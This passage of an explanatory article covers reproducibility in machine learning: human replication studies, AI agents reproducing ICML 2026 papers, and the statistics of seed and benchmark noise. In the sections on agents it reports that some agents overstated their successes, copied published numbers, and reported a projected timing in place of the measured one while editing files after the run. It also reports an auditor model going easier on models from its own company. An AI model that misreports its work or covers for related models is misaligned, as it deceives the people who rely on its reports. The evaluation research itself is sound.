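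The share of reproducible papers could therefore be anywhere from about a third to more than three quarters. The two rates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, however. If their errors are independent, a range of roughly 40% to 74% is more reasonable, though still wide.

These ranges account only for sampling error, and the estimate also depends on what counts as a success. If only full successes count, the two rates fall to 5/7 and 1/15, and the estimate drops from 64% to 48%. The remaining 9% of papers use private data. Coakley and colleagues say they exclude these papers, but their sum adds nothing for them, which has the same effect as counting them all as irreproducible. Among papers with open data, the estimate is 70%.

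The estimate's biggest assumption is that a paper with a code link in 2024 is like one of the seven papers whose code Gundersen and colleagues could find and read. Sharing code was rare when those seven papers came out, and those who did may have taken unusual care, whereas many links now lead to incomplete code. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain and say they used the best data they could find. The 64% figure is best read as a measure of how much authors share, converted into a success rate using 22 old papers.

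### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table shows why these percentages can't be used to rank fields, for example to conclude that machine learning does better than computer systems research. It includes *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), which compared original scores with those from repeated experiments in research on language.

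| Study | Sample | Effort | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting | Computer systems papers, mostly from 2012 | 30 minutes, then unlimited | The code was available and built | 32.3%, then 48.3% |
| Raff | 255 papers he wanted to implement | No fixed limit | New code confirmed at least 75% of claims | 63.5% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22 highly cited papers with open data | 40 hours | At least one experiment agreed | 50% |
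| Belz and colleagues | 513 pairs of scores | Varied | The two scores were the same | 14% |

The success rate depends on the rule used to define success, even for the same attempts. If Gundersen and colleagues had required at least 75% of the finished experiments to agree, which is close to Raff's rule, all five partial successes would have counted as failures, one of them narrowly, at 74%. Their success rate would have fallen from 50% to 27%, and the rate for papers without code would have fallen to one in 15, or 7%.

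That 7% and Raff's 63.5% both come from attempts to rebuild methods without the authors' code, under roughly the same rule. The gap is too wide for chance alone, and one set of papers is unlikely to have been nine times as reliable as the other. Much of the gap must come from Raff's choice of papers, his experience and the time he allowed himself.

Belz and colleagues used the strictest rule. A reimplementation of Veinwise that scored 92.4% instead of 92.5% would count as different, although the gap would not matter to growers or researchers. Of 436 repeated scores that did not match, 59.2% were worse than the original. If small random differences were the only cause, about half should have been worse. Authors may have reported their better runs, or people repeating the work may have made mistakes or missed a step.

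Two studies aren't necessarily comparable just because the papers they tested shared the same kind of material. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of seven papers with code and data (86%). They report that Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, reproduced only two of eight language-processing papers that also had both (25%). These samples are so small that the true rates could be the same, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (49% to 97% and 7% to 59%).

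Time limits matter as well, and a little mathematics makes the reason clear. Let $T$ be the time that a particular team would need to reproduce a paper, with $T = \infty$ if they never could. A study that stops after time $t$ measures

$$F(t) = \Pr(T \leq t),$$

which can only rise as $t$ increases. Collberg and Proebsting measured two points on such a curve for building code, one at half an hour and one with no limit. Gundersen and colleagues measured one point at 40 hours. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, so a 40-hour limit would have turned it into a failure. In a small randomised study by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, people repeated results from 20 machine-learning and social science papers. A fifth of the sessions in which they worked without AI reached the three-hour limit before they had finished.

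Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the same people apply the same rules throughout. This makes Gundersen and colleagues' comparison of papers with and without code useful, even though its percentages may not apply elsewhere. AI agents make such comparisons easier to run. In *RECLAIM* (2026), for instance, one agent reproduced 41% of the papers for which it ran the authors' code and 12% of those it had to reimplement.

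To make future studies easier to compare, Raff suggests that researchers record how long each attempt took and who made it, as well as whether it succeeded, and treat unfinished attempts as unfinished rather than failed. Medical statisticians do much the same with patients who have not recovered when a trial ends. Readers could then estimate how likely a person with a given background is to reproduce a paper in a week, which is more useful than knowing whether someone eventually did.

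## What AI agents found when they repeated accepted papers

Since 2025, researchers have begun using AI agents for the slow work of reproducing papers. An agent is a language model that can write and run programs and use the results to choose what to try next. One person can run many agents at once, and in the summer of 2026 volunteers used them to examine more than 2,000 papers from a single conference.

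### How an agent repeats a paper

These agents do more than AuditOwl, the system with which Iversen and colleagues inspected released code without repeating whole studies. They typically go through five steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A person or a model picks out the results to test and decides what would count as a match. *RECLAIM*, for example, fixes one target per paper in advance. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that link images and text, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard image benchmark.
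2. **Build the environment.** The agent downloads whatever the authors released, installs the software libraries and repairs what doesn't work. If there is no code, it writes the method from the paper.
3. **Run the experiment**, often on a small scale first to see whether the program works.
4. **Compare** the new number with the published one.
5. **Have the evidence judged.** A second model reads the logs, scripts and output files, and decides whether the number came from the right experiment.

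The audit is necessary because agents often misjudge their own work. Four agents made 400 attempts to reproduce *RECLAIM*'s papers and reported 128 successes, but the auditor found only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overstated its successes, reporting 43 when the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash understated them, reporting 19 when the auditor found 27. In nine attempts, the agent just copied a number from the authors' files.

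The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Agents also gave up early, using an average of 29% of their computing budget in failed attempts.

### Scores since PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025), the best-known early test of this ability, tested whether agents could reproduce 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code. Starace and colleagues worked with the original authors to divide the job into 8,316 small tasks that a language model could grade. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. This score averages partial credit, so it doesn't mean that the agent reproduced a fifth of the papers. Machine-learning PhDs who tried some of the same papers did better.

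Newer tests use different papers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with PaperBench scores. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks from 12 areas of science. The best of ten agent configurations scored 59.08% with partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). There were 71 tasks that none of the ten fully reproduced. Agents often built and ran a plausible model but failed to show that the result supported the paper's claim.

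An agent's success depends heavily on what it is given. On *RECLAIM*'s 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, the best success rate was 41% when the authors had released everything, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code. These rates probably understate what the best agents could do, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Recent models have practically solved CORE-Bench, an older and easier benchmark in which agents only have to rerun code that is known to work.

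### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, told them to list a paper's major claims and give each one a page in a public logbook, with the commands, scripts and results. They were to test each claim with a substantial experiment if they could, and otherwise could run a much smaller one if they labelled it "toy" and explained why. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), an automated judge then assessed the logbooks.

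The event's organiser, Abubakar Abid, summarised the results in August in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. He reported that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) counted as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

The other 49% of papers had no verified claim, but they aren't necessarily wrong. Many claims stayed undecided because the authors had not released something essential or because the test was too small. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which could account for nearly half of the 23% counted as "contested".

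Some of the errors were real, and they varied widely. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose theory used a different loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) from its code. In another case, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long, had distorted an evaluation. Some counterexamples appeared only late in a run, so short experiments had missed them. All these papers had passed peer review a few months earlier. Authors confirmed several findings and began making corrections.

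The organisers rechecked every claimed falsification and found that some were mistakes by the participants. Abid concludes that people still have to look for faulty assumptions, interpret what happens in long runs and judge results that can't be expressed as a number.

A separate project examined only the 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for talks, the most selective category. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, completed reruns for 105 of them. The reruns reproduced more than 80% of a paper's claims in only eight cases. One paper claimed that its method trained 0.77% of a model's parameters (its internal numbers), but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Four papers relied on models that their owners have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

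The results are better than the figure of eight in 105 suggests. The agents reproduced about 28 to 30% of the median paper's claims, but that count includes experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. Without them, the median rises to between 42% and 50%.

### One corollary with two verdicts

The event's scoring is one reason to treat its verdicts with caution. Participants earned two points for a claim the judge marked verified or falsified, one for a toy result and none for an inconclusive one. ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, had 352 logbooks after 19 days, or more than 18 a day. A commenter who analysed the public records found that 142 of this participant's 267 falsified claims had also been marked "verified" in someone else's logbook, where the same paper's claim was worded identically. Across the event, 405 claims in 240 papers had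 both verdicts.

One of them was a corollary, a result that follows from a theorem. It covers a range of values of a quantity α, including the endpoint α = 2/3. ProCreations tested that endpoint at 60 widths and found that what the paper calls the balanced point was a local maximum, which contradicts the corollary, and the judge marked it falsified. Another participant, AceVikings, tested three widths and found that the corollary held at α = 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5. AceVikings also saw it fail at 0.66, just inside the boundary, but put this down to slow convergence, and the judge marked the corollary verified.

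The verdicts differed because the judge compared each logbook with the evidence in that logbook, as instructed, and the two logbooks contained different evidence. A verdict therefore applies to a single attempt, and two attempts at the same claim can receive opposite verdicts even if neither participant misreports anything.

The two attempts were not equally informative, however. If $A$ is the range of values the corollary covers and $P(\alpha)$ is what it asserts about each one, the corollary states

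$$P(\alpha) \ \text{for every } \alpha \in A.$$

One genuine counterexample refutes this claim, which no number of successful tests at other values could prove. The endpoint test was the better experiment but earned the same two points. The failure may still matter little in practice. If the corollary fails only at 2/3, excluding that value would repair it, although the miss at 0.66 suggests that someone should also check the values just below 2/3.

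### ReproBridge: five human runs for every result

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) checked far fewer papers, but much more carefully. It started with 742 "spotlight" papers, which ICML 2026 had singled out among those it accepted. Of these, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical, and *ReproBridge* picked 50 of them at random. It then dropped six for missing code or other artifacts, four that needed too much computing and four that relied on closed models, which left 36.

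The researchers took 1,463 scores from the main tables of these papers, all for the papers' own methods. Five people then tried to reproduce each score on separate servers, starting from the papers' released code. They could use coding agents but had to inspect the work. If a paper didn't state its choice of seeds, they had to choose them before seeing a score. They also could not keep repeating a valid run until its score came close to the published one.

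To separate mistakes from chance, Wang and colleagues write the score from any attempt as

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the score that the experiment described in the paper would give on average, $D$ is the shift caused by doing something different, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation that averages out to zero. Suppose an agent trains Veinwise with a learning rate ten times too high, which lowers its accuracy by two points on average. Then $D = -2$. If the agent repeats the run $n$ times with different seeds, the average score is

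$$\bar{Y} = \mu + D + \bar{\varepsilon}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar{\varepsilon}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run. More runs reduce the random part but leave the two missing points exactly where they were. An agent that makes the same mistake every time can therefore be precisely wrong. The learning rate is a realistic example, since one of the 36 papers gives it as $10^{-4}$ and its code uses $10^{-3}$.

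The five human runs estimate $\mu$ and the size of $\varepsilon$, on the assumption that all five people did what the paper describes. If their scores have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, a published score is "numerically compatible" when it lies within

$$\bar{x} \pm \max\left\{2.776\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\ 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right\}.$$

The first term is about three standard deviations, which allows for the uncertainty of having only five runs, and the second keeps the range from becoming unreasonably narrow.

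By this rule, 1,029 of the 1,463 results (70.3%) were compatible. Another 183 ran but gave a different score, so 85% of the measured results were compatible. Missing files, broken software or faulty code blocked 186 others, and the remaining 65 needed too much computing or access that was restricted.

The rule allows a fairly wide range of scores. If five runs of Veinwise averaged 92.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the compatible range would be 90.7% to 93.7%, which includes both the published 92.5% and the baseline's 91.0%. Wang and colleagues also left baselines out of their sample, so they tested whether a method gets its published score but not whether it beats a baseline.

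The three projects examined the same conference and produced very different numbers:

| Project | Papers | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Reproductions | 2,226, chosen by participants | Paper fully reproduced | 12% of papers |
| SAI | 105 chosen for talks | More than 80% of claims reproduced | 8% of papers |
| ReproBridge | 36 spotlights with usable code | Published score compatible with five human runs | 70% of results |

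None of these figures is the success rate for ICML 2026. They differ largely because of the rules used to calculate them, as the human reproduction rates do. If one of a paper's ten claims fails, the paper can miss being fully reproduced, while ReproBridge would count the other nine claims as successes. ReproBridge also gave more weight to papers with more results and excluded papers whose code nobody could find.

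### Better instructions for the next agent

Someone who gets an experiment to work usually learns things that the released files don't explain, such as which library version is compatible. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 work through each of the 36 papers and save what it learned in a "refined artifact", which contains repaired code, a procedure for setting up the software, a script to start each experiment, and a guide that explains the choices and lists any conflicts between the paper and the code.

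Four models then attempted the 1,029 compatible results in fresh sessions, some with the authors' files and some with the refined artifact. The average success rate was 76.4% with the authors' files and 92.6% with the refined artifact. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved the most, from 67.6% to 90.8%, while Opus 5 improved from 89.2% to 94.7%.

These rates apply only to results that people had already reproduced. Counting the other 434 as failures would put the success rates over the full set at about 54% and 65%. The gain also includes the work that Opus 5 had done beforehand. In a smaller test, agents succeeded on 73.9% of results with the authors' files, 81.2% with the code and logs from an earlier attempt, and 93.0% with the full refined artifact.

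Some of the repairs show how easily a sound result can seem irreproducible. The public code for *Effective Model Pruning* gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent that ran it got an error measure of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. With the labels corrected, the agent got 2.288, close to the published figure. Another paper didn't specify how to combine four distances, so an agent added them up and reported 60. The refined artifact specified taking the average, which gave 15.

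### Can automated verdicts be trusted?

ReproBridge provides good evidence about false alarms because people had already obtained all 1,029 results. In the first round, the four models failed 973 times with the authors' files. In 813 of those cases (84%), the same model succeeded with the refined artifact. The failures included 348 in which the agent got a number that didn't match. At an event like the Open Reproductions, some of those mismatches might well have become falsifications. (The refined artifacts also turned 136 successes into failures, partly because they can preserve a wrong decision.)

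An agent can also match a paper's score without properly repeating the work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent and the main auditor, rejected about 10% of the matching scores that agents had obtained with the authors' files, and 20% of Gemini's. In one case, an agent had to time a stage of training. It measured 32.5 seconds but reported a projection of 206 seconds, and it edited the files after the program had finished.

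Two people checked 818 of the outcomes and judged 39 invalid. Codex had caught 31 of these, and Claude, the second auditor, had caught 24. Each wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid outcomes. When these auditors reject a result they are usually right, but they miss a fair number of invalid ones.

Claude was particularly lenient towards the newer Claude models. Using the authors' files, Opus 5 produced 961 matching scores, of which Codex rejected 43 and Claude none. For Sonnet 5 the counts were 51 and four. Claude did reject 119 of Gemini's, against 173 for Codex. Perhaps a model has trouble seeing the faults in its relatives' work, or perhaps the Claude models' violations were subtler. Either way, it seems unwise to let a model audit agents from the same company without a second auditor. (The refined artifacts improved every model's success rate whichever auditor was used.)

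*RECLAIM* also compared its auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, with human graders. Their judgments of which attempts had succeeded matched with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and equals 1 when there are neither. That level of agreement is good enough to compare groups of papers, but not to accuse a particular author of publishing a false result.

Errors in favour of a paper may be harder to find than errors against it, because few people have a reason to dispute a "verified" label. A falsification gives the authors a reason to object, and at the ICML event the organisers also did a second check of falsifications.

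### What checking now costs

An attempt at one of *RECLAIM*'s papers cost $12.21 on average, including computing, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. In ReproBridge, one pass through the 36 papers with the authors' files cost between $11 and $97 per paper in model fees, depending on the model. The human studies allowed up to 40 hours of skilled work per paper, and Raff spent years on some papers. For small experiments with public code, the labour involved is no longer a convincing reason not to check a result.

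Training a large model costs the same whether a person or an AI agent starts the run. According to Huxiu, SAI estimated that fully repeating one of the ICML talk papers would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google's public prices. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and nearly $2.2 million for one. Hugging Face gave the first 750 participants in its event $20 each in computing credit. Participants could also use their own machines, but most of them clearly could not repeat the larger experiments at full size.

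The agents scaled the experiments down, sometimes so far that little of the paper remained. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tried to reproduce a paper about processing very long texts. JIghomena gave ten mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a different model from the paper's, and recorded an accuracy of 30%. The test, which JIghomena labelled toy-scale, has almost no bearing on the paper's claims.

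Even a more sensible small test is hard to interpret. If Veinwise loses to the baseline when trained on 500 photographs instead of 16,000, it may just need more data, and if it wins, the advantage may disappear with the full set. Low budgets also lead people to choose claims they can test cheaply. Jansen Tang, who led the leaderboard, describes several logbooks as reproductions on an ordinary processor, which suits mathematical papers far better than papers on large language models.

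Refined artifacts could spread the cost over many users. The artifacts for the 36 papers cost $139.61 each in model fees and reduced later agents' fees by about a fifth. At that rate, the three Claude models would have to repeat the whole collection 8 to 13 times to recover the cost. Gemini would have to repeat it about 76 times because it is so much cheaper to run. Few papers will attract that much interest, so savings alone won't justify the work for most of them. Wang and colleagues mainly want authors to run the process before they submit, when they can still correct a wrong learning rate in the paper or the code.

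## Gains no larger than the variation between runs

A published score depends partly on the random seed, even when the paper matches its code and anyone who runs that code gets the same score. If changing the seed can shift the score by as much as the reported gain, readers can't tell whether the gain came from the new method or from a favorable seed.

### What fixing the seed does

A computer produces its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from the seed, so with the same seed, Veinwise makes the same random choices and gets the same score. This helps people check a rerun. But running Veinwise and the baseline a hundred times with seed 42 gives the same two scores every time, so the repeats add no evidence that Veinwise is better. Giving both methods the same seed doesn't cancel out luck either, because models with different structures turn the same random numbers into different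 starting points.

Scores can vary because of:

- the initial weights, which are the internal numbers a model starts from
- the order in which the model sees the training examples
- the split of the data into training and test sets
- the search for hyperparameters, which often tries settings at random
- the hardware and software, which can round numbers or order calculations differently

Setting a random seed doesn't control variation caused by hardware and software. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) report in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that results changed with the model of graphics processor and the version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. For one of their five tasks, they could not get identical results even with every seed fixed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for setting seeds, but warns that the strictest settings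 can slow training and may not cover every operation.

### A gain of 0.3 points

Suppose another team publishes Veinwise 2. They train both versions with five seeds each. The original averages 92.5% and the new version 92.8%, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points for both. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{5} + \frac{0.3^2}{5}} \approx 0.19.$$

The gain is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence that Veinwise 2 is better than the original. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.74 points, so Veinwise 2 could be slightly worse than the original or better by more than twice the reported gain.

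More runs would help. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, when the standard deviation is $\sigma$, each method needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. Here $\delta$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.3, so the team would need about 16 runs of each version. A gain half as large would need four times as many.

Now suppose the team changes nothing at all. They run the original Veinwise five times under a new name and report only the best score. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, the expected best of $n$ runs is

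$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + c_n\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is about 0.85 for three runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With five runs, the best score is on average 1.16 × 0.3, or 0.35 points, above the mean. That is more than the gain claimed for Veinwise 2, and it involves no improvement whatsoever. A rerun with the winning seed would reproduce it exactly.

Reporting the best of five for both methods removes this advantage only if their scores vary equally. If one method had the same average but a standard deviation of 0.6, its best run would score 0.70 points above that average instead of 0.35, so this practice favors methods whose scores vary more. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a way to automate the search for a good seed.

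### Two earlier warnings

An early example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a standard algorithm ten times to make a simulated creature run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The groups looked like two different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. This shows that five runs can mislead people, but not how often, because a valid test would find such a strong difference between identical methods only about once in 600 attempts.

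Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven well-known works had used. Most had between three and nine, and two had averaged only their best few runs. The choice of software affected the results too. With the same settings, one version of an algorithm earned an average reward of 3,576 and another earned 1,046.

Bouthillier and colleagues later measured the sources of variation separately. Their five tasks included recognising objects in small photographs and judging whether a film review was positive. For each source within training, they trained a model 200 times, varying only that source. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and changing the order of the examples or repeating the hyperparameter search each caused about as much as changing the weights. Researchers usually varied only the initial weights,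 so they missed much of the uncertainty. The total variation was about as large as typical published improvements.

They proposed a test based on how often method A beats method B:

1. Split the data at random, train both methods on the same split and record which scores higher.
2. Repeat this with new splits and seeds.
3. Calculate the share of the $k$ pairs that A won, where $s_i^A$ and $s_i^B$ are the two scores in pair $i$:

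$$\hat{P}(A > B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[s_i^A > s_i^B\right].$$

4. Resample the pairs many times to get a confidence interval for this share.
5. Conclude that A is better if the lower limit is above 0.5 and the upper limit is above 0.75.

The lower limit guards against results due to chance. The upper limit screens out trivial gains, but leniently, because the data only have to be compatible with A winning more than three quarters of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that 29 pairs would keep the rates of false alarms and misses at about 5% each.

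If the true gain of Veinwise 2 were 0.3 points, it would beat the original in about 76% of independent pairs, just above the threshold. But five pairs are too few to establish this, because if Veinwise 2 won four of them, the confidence interval would run from 40% to 100%.

In simulations, comparing single runs gave a false alarm about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. With 50 runs per method, the proposed test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. The test requires retraining both methods, so it can't be used on a model that a company offers only over the internet.

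### Testing reasoning models again

Language models add another source of randomness because they usually choose each word partly by chance. The same trained model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In 2025, many teams claimed to have improved the mathematical reasoning of small models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested these models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

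Many of the claims relied on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2024 test set has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Other teams had tested their models with different software and settings, and with one to 64 attempts per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested every model on the same type of processor with the same software, tuned the settings for each model and averaged its AIME score over ten runs.

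The table shows their results for models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It gives each gain in percentage points, followed by a standard error calculated from the variation between the ten runs.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 (2.9) | 0.4 (2.4) |
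| Open-RS3 | 1.0 (2.1) | 2.4 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | 3.3 (2.4) | 1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 (2.0) | 4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.1) |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but none of their three models was significantly better than the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues considered only DeepScaleR's improvements robust across benchmarks.

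AIME 2024 scores also varied with the computers used. Across five computing clusters, an Open-RS model's scores differed by up to 8 points and a larger DeepSeek model's by up to 6. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because even on identical machines, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by about 4 points.

Other gains were far too large to be noise. Reinforcement learning raised one Qwen model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 64.3% to 79.4%. Training on worked solutions from stronger models sometimes produced even larger gains. OpenThinker2, which was trained this way, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for an ordinary Qwen model. The study shows that several teams claimed improvements too small for their tests to detect, but it doesn't show that progress in reasoning was an illusion.

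The seeds in this study affected only the models' answers, since nobody retrained the models. A new training run might have produced a better or worse Open-RS.

### More runs don't add more questions

STILL-3 gains 6.0 points on AIME 2024, more than two standard errors, but Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement for it overall. One reason for caution about the gain is that all ten runs used the same 30 problems, which may happen to suit the model.

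Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of uncertainty. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is a model's score on question $x$ with random choices $\epsilon$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right is data noise, which arises because the test contains these questions and not other equally good ones. The second is prediction noise, which arises because a model's answers to the same question vary. Averaging more runs reduces only the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that never change their answers and score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions. Repeating the test would give the same scores every time, but the two-point gap could easily disappear with 100 new questions.

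*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the mistake of counting repeated answers to the same problem as separate questions. A popular index runs models ten times on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which gives 300 answers. Treating these as 300 separate questions gives a p-value that is much too small, and adding runs can make it arbitrarily small.

A better approach is to compare the models question by question, since the same questions are usually hard for both. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test when only their totals are compared. Pairing their answers to each question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because, in current benchmarks, prediction noise (variation in a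 model's answers to the same question) is usually larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions).

Benchmark designers can calculate in advance how small a difference their test can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026) does this for a benchmark with 322 items. If two systems disagree on a fraction $d$ of $n$ items, with one right and the other wrong, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about

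$$3.42\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

These estimates use a strict 1% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detection. The top five systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, so the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points. The largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points, so the benchmark can't rank them. If the two versions of Veinwise disagreed on 3% of the 4,000 photographs, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.9 points, three times the reported gain.

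Scores for AI agents on longer tasks also vary between runs, and most papers report only one run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two sets of tools and two randomness settings. Each combination was run ten times on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

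Variation remained even when the researchers set the models to choose the most likely token (a word or part of a word) every time, because of small differences in how computers do the calculations. In one case, two runs of the same model were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one searched for code in a specific file while the other searched the whole folder, and only the second solved the problem. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team would need nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. These run counts assume the same 500 problems each time, so they don't account for variation from the choice of problems.

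Retraining can add still more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a model was trained repeatedly with only the seed changed, its scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested. Until then, the team had treated differences smaller than this as evidence that one recipe was worse than another.

### Choosing which results to report

Authors can also get a lucky result by testing on many datasets and reporting the best ones. Suppose a worthless change to Veinwise has a 5% chance of appearing to improve it significantly on any one dataset. With 13 independent datasets, the chance of at least one such result is $1 - 0.95^{13}$, or about 49%.

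In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. They looked for the four datasets that would make each method look best, since papers typically use three to six. With datasets chosen this way, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced by about 40% the risk of wrongly naming a method the best.

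*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of datasets, includes a deliberately silly example of selective reporting. It "improves" a simple method by deleting the first quarter of every series. The change hurt performance overall across the archive, but the altered method clearly beat the original on the 20 datasets chosen for display. According to the paper, researchers who report only some datasets aren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. They might choose datasets that are quick to run, or that earlier papers used, and favour their own method by accident.

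The choice of metric can reverse a result too. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, II-Thought scored 2.5 points higher than its starting model when each had one attempt per problem, but 3.5 points lower when a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was correct. Both differences are small enough to be noise, but an author could honestly report either one and leave out the other.

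Companies make similar choices when they release a model. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 23 recent releases and found that 35% reported no results on any multilingual dataset. Of all the possible pairings of a model with a multilingual dataset, 93% had no reported result. Developers may have withheld some poor scores, or they may not have run the tests. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers published.

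Leaderboards can produce false significant differences even when every result is reported. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the usual tests for two models to comparisons among many.

### When more runs cost too much

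Many researchers reply that they can't afford to repeat large experiments, and often they are right. SAI's median estimate for fully repeating an ICML talk paper was about $8,900, so 16 repetitions would cost more than $140,000. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that cost is a serious problem for university groups like theirs, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. This is a good argument for running a finished model several times, which is usually much cheaper than training it, but it is less persuasive when one training run takes months.

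Researchers with a small budget can still use their runs well. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend searching for hyperparameters once, then varying everything else in each run. Changing only the initial weights leaves every run with the same data split, so their errors are correlated. If the average correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\sigma^2,$$

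which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred runs are worth about as much as two independent ones. Varying the split and the other random choices reduces the correlation at no extra cost. For 100 results, this took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when the researchers repeated the hyperparameter search every time. It was less accurate than the full procedure but much better than varying only the weights.

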